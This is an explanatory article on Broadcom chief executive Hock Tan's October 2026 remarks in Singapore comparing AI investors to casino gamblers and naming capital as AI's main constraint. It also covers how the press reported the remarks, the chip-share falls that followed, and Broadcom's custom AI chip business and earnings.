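# Hock Tan's October 2026 remarks on AI investors, AI spending and the supply of capital

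## The panel in Singapore and who spoke

Hock Tan is the chief executive of Broadcom, an American company that designs chips, including chips for artificial intelligence (AI). On Monday 12 October 2026, Tan said on a panel at a bank's conference in Singapore that many AI investors do not know what they are investing in. He compared their position to being in a casino. He also said that companies were wasting money on AI, that computing power would stay scarce for years, and that a lack of capital might hold the industry back more than any shortage of equipment. Chip shares fell that day, and MarketWatch's *Was Broadcom CEO bullish or bearish on AI?* (2026) reported that people in the market gave his comments as one reason.

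Tan's warning drew notice partly because few companies have earned as much from the AI boom as his company, Broadcom, and the investors he criticised supply much of the money that pays for its chips.

### The conference

The host was DBS, a Singapore bank that Fortune's *The Intelligence Dividend* (2025) describes as the largest and most profitable in Southeast Asia. It was the bank's first Asia Future Forward Conference. The theme was "Intentional AI", which Lee (2026), in *Discussing the future of AI in Singapore and Asia*, explains as the belief that AI's effect depends more on how people apply it than on the technology itself. DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, told Lee that the bank wanted a place to explore the questions that the next phase of AI growth would raise. The conference also had a business purpose, since DBS wants clients to see it as a neutral go-between that can bring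 capital to AI projects across Asia.

About 700 of the bank's corporate and wealth-management clients came, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI重塑全球格局，首届星展亚洲前瞻峰会2026在新加坡举办* (2026). So when Tan complained about investors who do not understand AI and companies that get nothing from it, his audience probably included many of both. The bank lends to builders of data centres and uses AI heavily. It estimates that its more than 2,000 AI and data models produced about one billion Singapore dollars in economic value in 2025. The host was therefore claiming the sort of return that Tan went on to say most companies cannot find.

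The chip makers' panel was one session in a full day. The evening before, *首屆星展亞洲峰會明登場聚焦AI TikTok周受資、Intel陳立武等重量級領袖對談*, on the Taiwanese site 鉅亨網, listed the programme. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister and finance minister, would talk one-to-one with Tan Su Shan, and TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, would discuss human potential in an age of AI. A co-founder of Hesai Technology would cover robots and smart devices. Jenny Johnson, head of the asset manager Franklin Templeton, would join a session on where capital is moving.

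The accounts differ slightly on what the chip makers' panel was about. 鉅亨網 reported that it was about where the next trillion dollars of AI value would arise. *'Wasting money, spending tokens'* (Tan and Tan, 2026), an article in the Singapore daily The Business Times, reported afterwards that the speakers had discussed the source of the next trillion dollars of investment. Investment is money that goes into the industry, and value is what customers get out of it. The distinction matters because much of what Hock Tan said concerned the gap between the two.

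### The speakers and what they sell

All three people on the stage have the surname Tan. Hock Tan, called Tan from here on, runs Broadcom. Deutscher (2026), in *Intel, Broadcom CEOs flag AI industry challenges at financial event*, lists the company's two main products for AI data centres as network processors and custom AI accelerators. Network processors move data between the machines in a data centre. An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI quickly, and a custom one is designed with and for a single customer. The Chinese business journalist 郑 (2026), in *博通、英特尔CEO警告资金成为AI扩张瓶颈，美股多只半导体股下跌*, names Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, among the companies that develop such chips with Broadcom. According to its earnings report, Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $16.7 billion in the three months to 2 August.

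Broadcom also has a large software business that has little to do with accelerators. According to CIO Dive, buying VMware made Broadcom a heavyweight in business software. Tan therefore sells to ordinary corporations as well as to the companies that build AI, which gives him some view of both ends of the market.

Lip-Bu Tan is the chief executive of Intel, whose main products are central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run a computer's ordinary programs. For some years CPUs seemed to be of minor importance in AI. Demand has since risen because AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, need CPUs to run the tools they use. Intel disclosed in September that it could fill only half of its orders, according to Deutscher.

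The moderator, Tan Su Shan, became the first woman to lead DBS in 2025. She had been at the bank for more than 15 years and had earlier held senior posts at Morgan Stanley and Citi, according to Fortune's *Shaping Asia's Financial Future with Tan Su Shan* (2025). She told Bloomberg on the day of the panel that markets were reassessing the risks of investing in AI, and that this was "not a bad thing", according to AsiaOne's *'AI lipstick' won't work* (2026).

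### How money moves through the AI industry

Tan's remarks ranged over every stage of a chain of payments, and they are hard to follow without it.

Investors provide money by buying shares or lending. Some of it goes to AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. Some goes to data centre owners, the biggest of which are known as hyperscalers and include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Hyperscalers can pay for much of their building with profits from other businesses, which most labs cannot do. The categories overlap, since Google also trains leading models.

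Data-centre owners then spend the money on chips, buildings and power equipment, and chip makers such as Broadcom and Intel earn their revenue from this spending. In *브로드컴 CEO "AI 성장 걸림돌은 반도체 아닌 자본*, the Korean reporter 박 (2026) explains Tan's warning about capital to mean that AI will grow more slowly if buyers cannot raise the money for chips, even if factories make plenty of them.

Labs rent or buy computing power for training and inference. Training builds a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting it along the way. The lab pays for this before the model has earned anything, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people end up using the model. Inference is running the trained model to answer users, and its cost rises with every answer.

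The customers at the far end are companies and consumers. Labs measure and bill the use of AI in tokens, small pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. A company that builds a lab's model into its own software typically pays for the tokens it sends and receives. Consumers more often pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, but the lab must still pay to process the tokens each question uses.

An example with invented numbers shows why sales alone do not reveal whether a lab makes money. Suppose a lab takes in $10 billion a year from customers and spends $4 billion on inference. It has $6 billion left. If it spends $9 billion in the same year on training its next model, it loses $3 billion overall, and investors have to cover the loss. Now let sales and inference costs both double the following year, to $20 billion and $8 billion. With the training bill unchanged, the lab earns $3 billion.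 If it raises training to $16 billion to keep up with a rival, it loses $4 billion, more than before, on twice the sales. (Salaries and other costs would come on top.)

A chip maker gets paid when a data centre is built, but investors get their money back only later, if customers have paid enough by then. Broadcom could therefore do very well for several years from a boom in which many investors lose money. It could not do so indefinitely, because orders for the next data centres depend on investors still being willing to pay for them.

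Tan made much the same point on the panel. He said the boom had so far centred on hardware companies, the sellers of "picks and shovels", a reference to the merchants who supplied gold miners. He thought the future value of AI probably lay with the builders of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which could push aside existing software companies. Tan and Tan quote him as saying, "If there're only picks and shovels, this phenomenon will not sustain." Of everything the press reported, this comes closest to answering the question the panel had to discuss.

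Some chip companies also help to fund their customers. 郑 points out that Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, owns shares in OpenAI and supplies it with computing power, and that Broadcom was reportedly in early talks to help OpenAI raise money for custom chips. Tan's remark that capital might run short also concerned his own customers' ability to pay Broadcom.

### Tan's claims

Five of Tan's claims got most of the coverage. The original reports came mainly from Bloomberg, CNBC and The Business Times.

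- Many investors have "no clue" what they are investing in, and set extreme expectations only to find that it is almost like being in a casino, Tan said, according to Bloomberg.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion, its sales pace in September stretched over a full year, shows that frontier models can bring in a great deal of money but does not show that selling them is profitable, Tan said in remarks that reached other outlets through Bloomberg and CNBC.
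- Most companies cannot find any return on what they spend on AI and are "just wasting money, spending tokens" to understand it, Tan said, according to The Business Times.
- Demand for computing power exceeds what the industry can supply, and the imbalance could last until 2029 or even 2030, Tan said, according to CNBC.
- Capital "might be the biggest constraint" on AI, ahead of shortages of memory, other chips and electricity, Tan said, also according to CNBC.

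The attributions to Bloomberg and CNBC come from later articles that draw on their reports. *‘They are in a casino’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a report for Fortune magazine, credits Bloomberg with the remark about investors and links to CNBC for the one about capital. Deutscher links to CNBC for the forecast of the shortage. *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒，AI发展最大制约因素是资本*, a Chinese digest of the two outlets' reports by 李, covers all five claims and adds Tan's caveat to the one about demand, that the need for computing could slow markedly if customers adopt advanced models more slowly than expected or if the models stop improving.

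The claim that the industry will be unable to meet demand for years makes it sound healthier than the claim that its customers waste their money. Both can be true if part of today's demand comes from customers who are still experimenting. Tan seems to have had something like this in mind, since Deutscher reports him saying that a sizable part of the labs' revenue from businesses comes from pilot projects, and that the labs should find more customers who earn a return on what they spend.

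Lip-Bu Tan agreed with much of it. He too named capital and its cost as the challenge ahead, and said that investors increasingly want to see a "real impact" from AI. He expected hardware to stay scarce for another two or three years, and made some more technical forecasts about chips and cheaper models.

### The lack of a transcript

Neither DBS nor Broadcom appears to have published a recording or transcript of the panel. The 30 July version of the bank's conference page, DBS's *Navigating Asia's Momentum*, predates the event by more than two months, so it doesn't show whether either was posted later. Searches for a later replay or transcript have found none. MarketWatch said on 13 October that it had asked both companies for a recording or transcript.

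Everything known about Tan's remarks therefore comes from journalists. Most articles in English, Chinese and Korean repeat a handful of original reports, so ten articles with the same quotation may all rely on one reporter's notes.

Even direct quotations vary. Hock Tan compared companies that experiment with AI to a child who spends a parent's money in a games arcade and learns nothing. Tan and Tan quote the amount as "$10", while Deutscher has "$10 of tokens", which makes the comparison a pun on the tokens that AI labs bill for. Hock Tan may have said it twice, or one reporter may have tidied the quotation. The difference matters little here because the point of the story is the same either way.

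The difference between reports matters more for the casino remark. Bloomberg presented it as a comment about investors in general, while the Hong Kong Economic Journal, as MarketWatch noted, presented it as a comment only about those who sell on short-term data.

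## What Tan meant by the casino remark, and how markets reacted

Bloomberg quoted only two short passages from Tan's comments about investors. "A lot of investors have no clue what they are investing in," he said, in the wording that Osmonbekov reprints. He also said that they "set very extreme expectations", "only to find out that it's almost like they are ..." Neither passage contains the word "gambler", which journalists added when they summarised him. The dispute over the remark is largely about what question Tan was answering, which the quotations don't show.

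### Two readings of the remark

In Bloomberg's version, Tan was criticising people who own AI investments. They buy shares in an AI company without knowing how it will make money, expect an enormous gain, and later discover that the result was mostly luck. If many investors do this, AI share prices depend partly on hopes that nobody has checked, and a cautious shareholder might want to sell.

In the Hong Kong Economic Journal's version, Tan was criticising people who sell. MarketWatch summarises that version in one sentence, saying that investors who sell on short-term data, such as the OpenAI sales figure that had moved markets the week before, are like gamblers in a casino. It is unclear whether the example came from Tan, the Journal or MarketWatch. The mistake in this version is to treat one number as if it settled what a company is worth. A shareholder who agreed with Tan would hold,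 or even buy from those selling, so the two versions amount to almost opposite advice.

The first half of the quotation fits Bloomberg's version better, because having "no clue what they are investing in" describes what people know about their holdings, not when they sell. "A lot of investors" is also a wide group. The second half could fit either version. Someone who sets extreme expectations and then seems to be in a casino could be a buyer whose hopes fade over several years, or could equally be a trader who wanted a bigger number last week and sold when it didn't come.

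Some of Tan's other remarks favour the Journal's version. On the panel he said that OpenAI's revenue "doesn't tell anything at this point" except that frontier models have a lot of room to grow. If the casino remark was part of the same answer, the Journal's version is a natural reading, because people had just traded heavily on a figure from which Tan thought they could learn very little.

Tan also had recent experience of extreme expectations. On 4 June, The Business Times' *Broadcom slides after AI chip outlook disappoints investors* (2026) reported that Broadcom's shares fell after it published its results. According to *亮眼财报后股价大跌？*, by the Chinese journalist 董, the company's quarterly revenue had passed $22 billion for the first time, up about 48% from a year earlier. But it forecast $16 billion of AI chip revenue for the following quarter, while some analysts had hoped for more than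 $17 billion, and at one point the shares were down by over 10%. Actual AI chip revenue that quarter was $16.7 billion, above the forecast but still below what those analysts had hoped for.

Bloomberg interviewed Tan in San Francisco within days of that fall. According to 董, he said that he tried not to think about the market's very high expectations or the share price, because watching it brought nothing but trouble. Broadcom's shares closed lower again in September, according to a headline at Yicai, the Chinese outlet that 郑 writes for, even though the company expected its AI revenue to double in each of the next two financial years. Given this history, Tan could easily have been complaining in October about investors who expect too much and sell when a company falls short.

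The casino comparison was already in use. The American investor Warren Buffett made it several times in 2026, according to 鉅亨網's *#賭場 新聞*, a running list of stories about casinos. In July he called the American stock market a church with a casino attached. He meant that short-term speculation was crowding out long-term investment, and he cited trading in one-day options, which are bets on a price at the end of the day, as an example of plain gambling. Buffett's meaning is closer to the Journal's version, although nothing shows that Tan had Buffett in mind.

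There is also evidence for Bloomberg's reading. On the evening of the panel, 李 (2026), a reporter for the Hong Kong site METROHK, wrote in *AI晶片需求續強 博通英特爾高層齊稱未見泡沫* that Tan had warned that investors did not understand the industry well enough and that it was as if they had walked into a casino. The article's headline was otherwise optimistic about AI. This evidence would be stronger if it were clear that 李 had heard the panel rather than relied on Bloomberg's report.

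The Journal publishes mainly in Chinese, so Tan's English was probably translated into Chinese and then back into English before MarketWatch printed it. MarketWatch also presents the remark as a paraphrase, while Bloomberg puts its version in quotation marks.

Most likely, each paper reported part of what Tan meant. He may have started from the OpenAI figure and the selling that followed it, then complained more generally about investors who do not know what they own, since people who do not understand a company are the most likely to sell its shares because of one number. In that case, the Journal reported what prompted the remark, and Bloomberg reported the general complaint. A recording would settle the matter. In Fortune's newsletter, *The problem with AI buyers (and investors)* (Nusca, 2026) repeated the quotation on 16 October and mentioned no clarification from Tan or Broadcom.

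### How the remark travelled through the press

Not all of the first reports mentioned the casino remark. Reuters published a story shortly before 3 p.m. in Singapore that left it out. *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*, the copy on the Utah news site KSL, makes only two brief points. The first is that Broadcom was getting over its shortages of memory and wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips), but capital would be the biggest constraint. The second is that Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that they could earn significant revenue. Anyone who read only this report would have thought Tan was rather pleased with the AI labs.

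Judging by the links in Osmonbekov's article, Bloomberg and CNBC then based their headlines on different remarks from the same panel. Bloomberg led with Broadcom's chief likening many AI investors to casino gamblers, while CNBC led with both chief executives warning that a capital crunch could become a bottleneck. Late that night, Tan and Tan's headline was about the money companies waste on tokens, and the line below it was about capital.

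李's headline at METROHK was that AI chip demand remained strong and that both executives saw no bubble. The casino remark appeared in the summary. Bloomberg's quotations from Tan, as Fortune reprints them, do not contain the word "bubble", so the reporter may have inferred the claim about a bubble from what the two men said about demand.

In mainland China, a different journalist named 李 combined Bloomberg's and CNBC's stories in one headline, which mentioned the gamblers before capital. Tan's forecast of a long shortage came near the end of the article. The next morning, 龙 led *英特尔和博通CEO同日警告：资本已成AI最大瓶颈，ROI比芯片更短缺* with capital and the claim that returns on investment were scarcer than chips. The article's summary changed Tan's "a lot of investors" to "some". 郑 omitted the remark about investors and put the warning about funding next to the fall in chip shares. In South Korea, 박 put capital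 in the headline and the casino remark in the line beneath it.

By Tuesday, readers in Seoul, Shanghai or Salt Lake City could have seen quite different accounts of the same conversation, which lasted about half an hour. MarketWatch reported on the disagreement and asked in its headline whether Tan was bullish or bearish on AI. Even so, it put "gamblers" in quotation marks, although Bloomberg's quotation mentions only the casino.

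Fortune picked up the story on Thursday 15 October, with a headline that began with the quotation "They are in a casino". According to the article, Tan had said "it's almost like" they are in a casino, so the headline turned a loose comparison into a flat statement. Fortune also contrasted the billions that Broadcom makes from AI with its chief executive's low opinion of AI investors. Tan had not drawn that contrast himself. It is fair, but it moved the article's focus further towards the investors and away from the shortage of capital.

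The next day's newsletter carried a shorter version, and one of its cuts changed the meaning. Osmonbekov's article had reported Tan's view that OpenAI's revenue was a sign of a workable business for AI labs but did not guarantee a profit, and then quoted him as saying "it doesn't tell anything at this point", referring to the revenue figure. The newsletter kept the quotation but dropped the figure and the favourable half of Tan's view. Readers would struggle to tell what "it" referred to, and might think Tan was dismissing OpenAI's whole business. The newsletter also did not mention capital or the hardware shortage.

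About a week after the panel, 三立新聞網's *不懂AI就投資！博通CEO批像賭徒 馬斯克酸「這句」* (2026) went further still. The Taiwanese broadcaster's headline was about people who invest in AI without understanding it, and according to its summary, the two executives reminded investors not to chase rising prices blindly into a huge financial crisis. That sounds like advice to get out of the market, but Bloomberg's quotation contains no advice.

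### Three replies

MarketWatch quoted two people who took opposite sides. Rich Privorotsky heads a Goldman Sachs trading desk in Europe that deals in index funds and other products whose prices follow a group of shares. He said the press had taken Tan's comparison "wildly out of context", and pointed out that both companies had reaffirmed exceptionally strong demand for another two or three years, and possibly until 2030.

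Privorotsky was right about the demand, but that doesn't mean Bloomberg got the casino remark wrong. Chips can sell very well while many buyers of AI shares have no idea what they own. To show that the quotation was out of context, Privorotsky would need to know what else Tan said, and MarketWatch does not say whether he had heard the panel. His bank, Goldman Sachs, also has some interest in the matter. 郑 reports that Nvidia named it in August as one of the partners in a plan to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure.

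Wolf Richter, who writes the financial blog Wolf Street, said the comment "strikes at an essential truth". He said it remained uncertain how AI labs would make money, how their customers would profit, and what return the builders of infrastructure would get. He said the biggest constraint was financing it all.

This summarizes Tan's other warnings well, but it defends a slightly different claim. Richter says the outcome is uncertain, while Tan, in Bloomberg's words, says investors don't understand what they are buying. A well-informed person can make an uncertain investment for good reasons. The casino is an awkward comparison for Tan's complaint, because a roulette player on a single-zero wheel loses on average about 2.7% of each stake, however well he understands the game. Tan's criticism of ignorance makes sense only if knowledge would help, so his "almost" deserves more weight than the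 headlines gave it.

The third reply was the best known and the least informative. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, shared a post about the remark on his social network X and added, "No crying in the casino." 三立新聞網 interpreted this as a warning that people who make risky AI investments must accept their losses. That is a reasonable guess, but the line could equally be a jibe at traders who panic over one sales figure, which is the Journal's reading.

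### What happened to share prices

Chip shares fell in New York on Monday 12 October. 박 reports that the Philadelphia semiconductor index of leading chip companies lost 2.7%. The iShares Semiconductor fund lost 3%, according to MarketWatch. 郑 reports the falls for individual companies, except Intel's, which 龙 reports.

| Company | Main business | Change on 12 October |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | −1.29% |
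| ASML | machines for making chips | −1.69% |
| Broadcom | custom AI chips, networking | −1.88% |
| AMD | AI chips, CPUs | −2.28% |
| Intel | CPUs | −3.20% |
| Micron | memory | −3.88% |
| SK Hynix (shares traded in the US) | memory | −4.02% |
| Arm | chip designs | −4.15% |
| SanDisk | storage | −5.97% |

On Tuesday the selling spread to Seoul. 박 wrote that morning that SK Hynix was down 7% to 8% and Samsung Electronics 5% to 6%. At 4:29 a.m. in New York, MarketWatch reported that the chip fund was down another 2% and Broadcom another 1% in thin premarket trading.

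The timing is consistent with the panel causing the falls. Reuters' report came out after Seoul's regular session had ended on Monday and more than six hours before New York opened. American investors could therefore react on Monday and Korean investors on Tuesday, and shares fell in that order. But Korean shares often follow the previous night's moves in American shares, whatever the cause. SK Hynix's American shares had already lost 4%, so part of the drop in Seoul was presumably the local price catching up.

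The casino remark explains the differences between companies less well. If Hock Tan had scared investors out of AI shares in general, or out of Broadcom in particular, Nvidia and Broadcom should have been among the worst hit, but they fell less than the index. Memory and storage companies fell most. On the panel, Hock Tan said that the memory shortage might end within a year, as 郑 reports, and Lip-Bu Tan thought that growth in memory might slow sooner than in other kinds of chip, as 박 reports. Memory makers earn more when memory is scarce, so investors in Micron or SK Hynix had more to fear from those two forecasts than from an insult to investors.

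That explanation isn't certain either. Memory shares tend to swing more than the rest of the sector on bad days. Broadcom's small fall may also just be how its shares behave, since they fell less than the chip fund in September too, when Broadcom had much more at stake. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay arguing for slower development of AI models, and investors worried that labs would need less computing power. Anthropic is one of Broadcom's most important customers, so the essay bore directly on Broadcom's future orders. On the next trading day, 14 September, the chip fund lost 5.6% and Broadcom 4.8%, according to 金融界's *博通(AVGO.US)CEO回击“AI刹车论”* (2026). The fund's fall around the October panel, where both executives said that demand would stay strong, was roughly half as large.

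Other news was also weighing on the sector. The OpenAI figure had unsettled investors the week before, and the data-centre company Firmus had withdrawn its share sale that Friday. 박 also mentions profit-taking, which is selling a share simply because it has risen a lot. ASML was due to report its results on Wednesday and the chip manufacturer TSMC on Thursday, and some holders may have preferred to sell first. From Wednesday onwards, price movements would have reflected those results as well as any remaining effect of the panel.

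Economists usually measure an announcement's effect on a share price by taking the price change in the minutes around it and subtracting the movement of the wider market. That works badly here because the remarks were public for hours while New York was closed, so Monday's opening price reflected both the panel and everything else that had happened since Friday afternoon. The panel as a whole probably contributed to the falls, since traders were citing it. But there is little reason to attribute more than a small part of them to the casino remark. Unlike several other things the two executives said that day, it contained no new information about anyone's orders or profits.

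### Other warnings that October

Others shared Tan's unease. On 7 October, five days before the panel, CNA's *‘Phenomenal’ amount of capital going into AI could be more spread out* (2026) reported that the American investor Ray Dalio had warned of a "classic bubble" at the Forbes Global CEO Conference. The chief executive of Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, also spoke there and thought that the money going into AI could be more spread out.

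A bubble is when prices rise well above what the underlying businesses are worth because buyers count on selling to someone else for more, so Dalio was making a claim about prices. Tan, even in Bloomberg's version, was talking about what investors know and expect. He didn't say that AI shares were overpriced, though the two often go together, and "very extreme expectations" suggests he thought some investors were paying too much. Investors who have no clue can also sell good companies too cheaply, and on the Journal's reading, that is more or less what Tan was accusing them of.

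DBS's head of research, 王俊文, took a calmer view the day after the panel. In *星展研究主管：AI市場或修正，但非科網翻版*, METROHK reporter 李 (2026) quotes him as expecting a possible correction but no repeat of the dot-com crash, the collapse of internet shares that began in 2000. Corrections are common, and usually mean a fall of about 10% from a recent peak. He said investment this time rests on actual earnings. He urged Asian companies to build AI into their existing businesses rather than settle for cosmetic changes.

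In September, the columnist Steven Porrello argued that the market was repeating a pattern not seen since the internet bubble, according to 鉅亨網. In November, 鉅亨網 also reported that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had roughly doubled since the start of 2023.

王俊文's argument works best for companies like Broadcom, which earn large profits now. It is weaker for AI labs, since OpenAI was still losing money, as Tan pointed out. Even the chip makers' earnings come partly from money investors have given the labs.

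## Broadcom's earnings from AI chips

Broadcom took in $16.7 billion from AI chips in the quarter to 2 August 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. A few very large customers place most of the orders. Investors now expect so much of the company that its shares have fallen after strong results.

### From a customer's design to a finished chip

The design of a custom chip starts with the customer, an AI lab or hyperscaler. Its engineers know the company's models, so they can specify which calculations the chip should do fastest, how much data it should hold in nearby memory and how much electricity it may use. They often design the core of the chip themselves.

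Broadcom turns that specification into a design a factory can make. Its engineers decide where to place billions of transistors and the wiring between them, and they add circuits Broadcom already owns, such as the fast links that carry data on and off the chip. Broadcom has no factories for processors like these, so it sends the finished design to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints it onto wafers. Packaging then joins the processor and its memory on a common base so that data travels only a short distance.

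Leading models are too big for one chip, so thousands of chips have to work together as one machine. Broadcom sells the switches that connect them. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), an account of the company's September call with analysts, describes a switch called Tomahawk Ultra that links thousands of accelerators. XPUs, Broadcom's name for its custom AI chips, made up 73% of AI revenue in the quarter to August. The rest, about $4.5 billion, came from networking.

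In April, Meta (2026) described the same division of work when it announced a larger partnership with Broadcom. Meta decides what its chips are for, mainly inference and recommending posts and videos, and Broadcom helps with chip design, packaging and networking.

### Custom chips and GPUs

The main alternative is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Nvidia dominates the GPU market. GPUs began as chips for drawing images and now run almost any AI model. Nvidia sells the same design to thousands of buyers, so it can spread the development cost across them.

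The customer for an XPU bears much of the design cost alone, so a custom chip makes sense only in huge numbers, which is why Broadcom has so few customers for these chips. To use invented prices, suppose a GPU costs $40,000, a custom chip that does the same work costs $20,000, and the design costs $1 billion. The customer breaks even at 50,000 chips. A company that needs a million saves $19 billion, while a company that needs 10,000 ends up $800 million worse off than if it bought GPUs.

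A custom chip can be cheaper to make and run because it leaves out whatever its owner doesn't need. Tan said on the September call that Jalapeno, OpenAI's first chip, could run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. He also said that a chip designed around one company's models would outperform any GPU. That was an overstatement, since he described Jalapeno as better than Nvidia's Grace Blackwell but only "comparable" to the newer Vera Rubin. The figures come from a company that sells the chip, and they cover OpenAI's workloads, which Jalapeno was built for.

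Custom chips gain this efficiency by being less flexible than GPUs. A custom chip usually takes years to develop, so the customer has to guess at the start what its models will look like when the chip is ready. If researchers find a better kind of model that needs different arithmetic, a GPU can probably run it, while the custom chip may run it badly. Owners can also rent unwanted GPUs to almost anyone. Meta limits this risk by using both kinds of chip. According to TechSpot, it has multi-gigawatt deals for GPUs with Nvidia and AMD alongside its agreement with Broadcom.

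Broadcom runs a risk too. If a customer cancels, nobody else is likely to want a chip designed for that customer's models.

### The customers and their orders

The industry measures large orders by the electrical power the equipment will draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Most of the figures below come from CRN's account of Tan's remarks. TechSpot reports Google's long-term agreement, and Meta's figures come from its own announcement and The Business Times.

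| Customer | Chip | Orders and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) | long-term agreement; tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year, which may include Anthropic's |
| Anthropic | Google's TPU | 1 gigawatt in 2026, 5 in 2027, possibly another 10 in 2028 |
| OpenAI | Jalapeno | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027; more than 5 of Jalapeno and its successor |
| Meta | Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) | more than 1 gigawatt committed; 3 by the end of 2028 |

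Not all of these are firm orders. Meta's announcement uses the word "commitment" only for the first gigawatt or so, and Anthropic's 10 gigawatts in 2028 are a possibility. But the plans have grown quickly. In April, TechSpot reported that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs starting in 2027. By September, Tan was talking about 5 gigawatts in 2027 alone, and he expected Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest XPU customer, with OpenAI second.

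This ranking helps explain why Tan talks about capital so much. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, told analysts that Broadcom was working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Tan said all the big customers together planned about 30 gigawatts. On those figures, roughly two thirds of the capacity is for two labs that depend heavily on outside money.

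### Revenue, profit and forecasts

Broadcom (2026) reported total revenue of $29.6 billion for the quarter to August, up 86% from a year earlier. AI chips now bring in more than half of its sales. AI revenue rose 221% from a year earlier and 54% from the previous quarter. The table combines AI figures for past years, taken from Broadcom's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), with the forecasts from the September call. Broadcom's financial years end around the start of November.

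| Financial year | AI revenue | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.2 billion | |
| 2025 | $20.2 billion | +65% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $58 billion | +187% |
| 2027 (forecast) | $115 billion | +98% |
| 2028 (forecast) | $230 billion | +100% |

CRN describes the $58 billion as Broadcom's total revenue, but that total had already passed $71 billion after nine months, so the figure must be AI revenue. It includes a forecast $21.7 billion for the fourth quarter. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026), Broadcom will publish that quarter's results on 9 December.

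Osmonbekov counted about $68 billion of AI chip revenue since late 2023, which is consistent with the table. Revenue for the 2024 and 2025 financial years combined was $32.4 billion, and subtracting the fourth-quarter forecast from $58 billion leaves about $36 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

Nvidia is still much bigger. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October, nearly as much as Broadcom expects from AI in all of its 2027 financial year.

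Broadcom keeps an unusually large share of its revenue. Its net profit for the quarter was $13.1 billion. Its capital expenditure was only $0.5 billion, and it had $13.7 billion of cash left over, or 46% of revenue. Other companies make the largest investments in the AI boom, with TSMC paying for the processor factories and Broadcom's customers paying for the data centres.

XPUs are less profitable per dollar of sales than some of Broadcom's other products. Broadcom's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, fell from about 78% to 75% over the year, excluding share-based pay and charges from past takeovers. But research spending fell slightly while revenue nearly doubled, so the margin after all operating costs rose from about 66% to 68%. Tan told analysts to stop focusing on gross margin. The figures support his view for now, but his argument would be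 weaker if growth slowed and research costs didn't.

The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 depend on supply as well as demand. Tan said that Broadcom had secured enough supply for both years, that demand for 2027 was higher still, and that he was holding back partly because customers might not have their data centres ready in time. He also said Broadcom could ship $350 billion of AI chips in two years without all 30 gigawatts being in use by then. Strong sales at Broadcom would therefore not prove that the chips were in use yet, because some could be sold before there is a data centre to house them.

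### How the shares fell on good news

Broadcom (2026) published its results on June 3, after the stock market closed. It reported the 48% rise in revenue and forecast revenue of $29.4 billion for the following quarter, up 84%. The next day the shares fell 12.59% to close at $418.91, according to the Miami Herald. At one point they were down more than 14%, a loss of about $315 billion in market value, according to Reuters' *Broadcom set to shed $300 billion in value* (2026).

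News reports disagreed on whether Broadcom's quarterly revenue had met analysts' expectations. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom revenue miss stuns Wall Street, and its stock sinks after-hours* (2026) said that revenue was lower than expected. Sharecast News' *Broadcom tumbles on weaker‑than‑expected AI chip guidance* (2026) said it was slightly higher, at $22.19 billion against $22.13 billion. The two outlets may have used different surveys of analysts. A gap this small can't explain a loss of almost $300 billion in market value.

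The fall in Broadcom's shares had more to do with its forecasts. Its forecast of AI revenue for the next quarter was about $1 billion below what some analysts had hoped for. SiliconANGLE reports that the shares dipped at first, then fell much further when Tan declined to raise a target of more than $100 billion of AI revenue in the 2027 financial year. He had repeated a forecast of roughly fivefold growth in two years, and investors had wanted a bigger one. Euronews' *AI giant Broadcom sheds $300bn in market value* (2026) called the results exceptional "by almost any standard measure" and attributed the fall to investors having got used to ever-higher forecasts.

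Before the results, the market valued Broadcom at about $2.27 trillion. Its net profit that quarter was $9.3 billion, and at that rate it would have taken 61 years to earn its market value. Investors paid that much for the shares because they expected profits to be several times larger within a few years.

Good news can easily lower a share price when investors expected even better. Suppose a company earns $10 a share, and investors expect $50 in three years and pay 20 times that future profit, or $1,000 a share. The company then forecasts $44. Its profit would still more than quadruple, but the share is now worth $880, a fall of 12%. If the forecast also makes investors less sure about later years, they may pay only 18 times future profit, or $792.

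Much of the optimism about Broadcom was very recent. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that the shares had risen 15% in the two weeks before the results, after strong figures from Marvell, a rival. Working back from the closing price, the shares stood at about $417 two weeks before the results and about $479 just before them. The fall to $419 wiped out almost exactly that gain and left the shares about 20% up for the year. People who had bought Broadcom because Marvell was doing well lost money when Broadcom did only what it had promised. This is fairly good evidence that investors had the "very extreme expectations" Tan described.

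It is weaker evidence that investors had no clue, because some of them had sensible reasons to sell. According to the Miami Herald, Tan also said in June that Broadcom would now sell "chips only". The company had also been offering complete racks of equipment, and dropping them would presumably reduce revenue, even if they earned little profit. The shares kept falling after the first shock, to $396.60 on 9 June, and the sellers turned out to be right, at least for the next three months.

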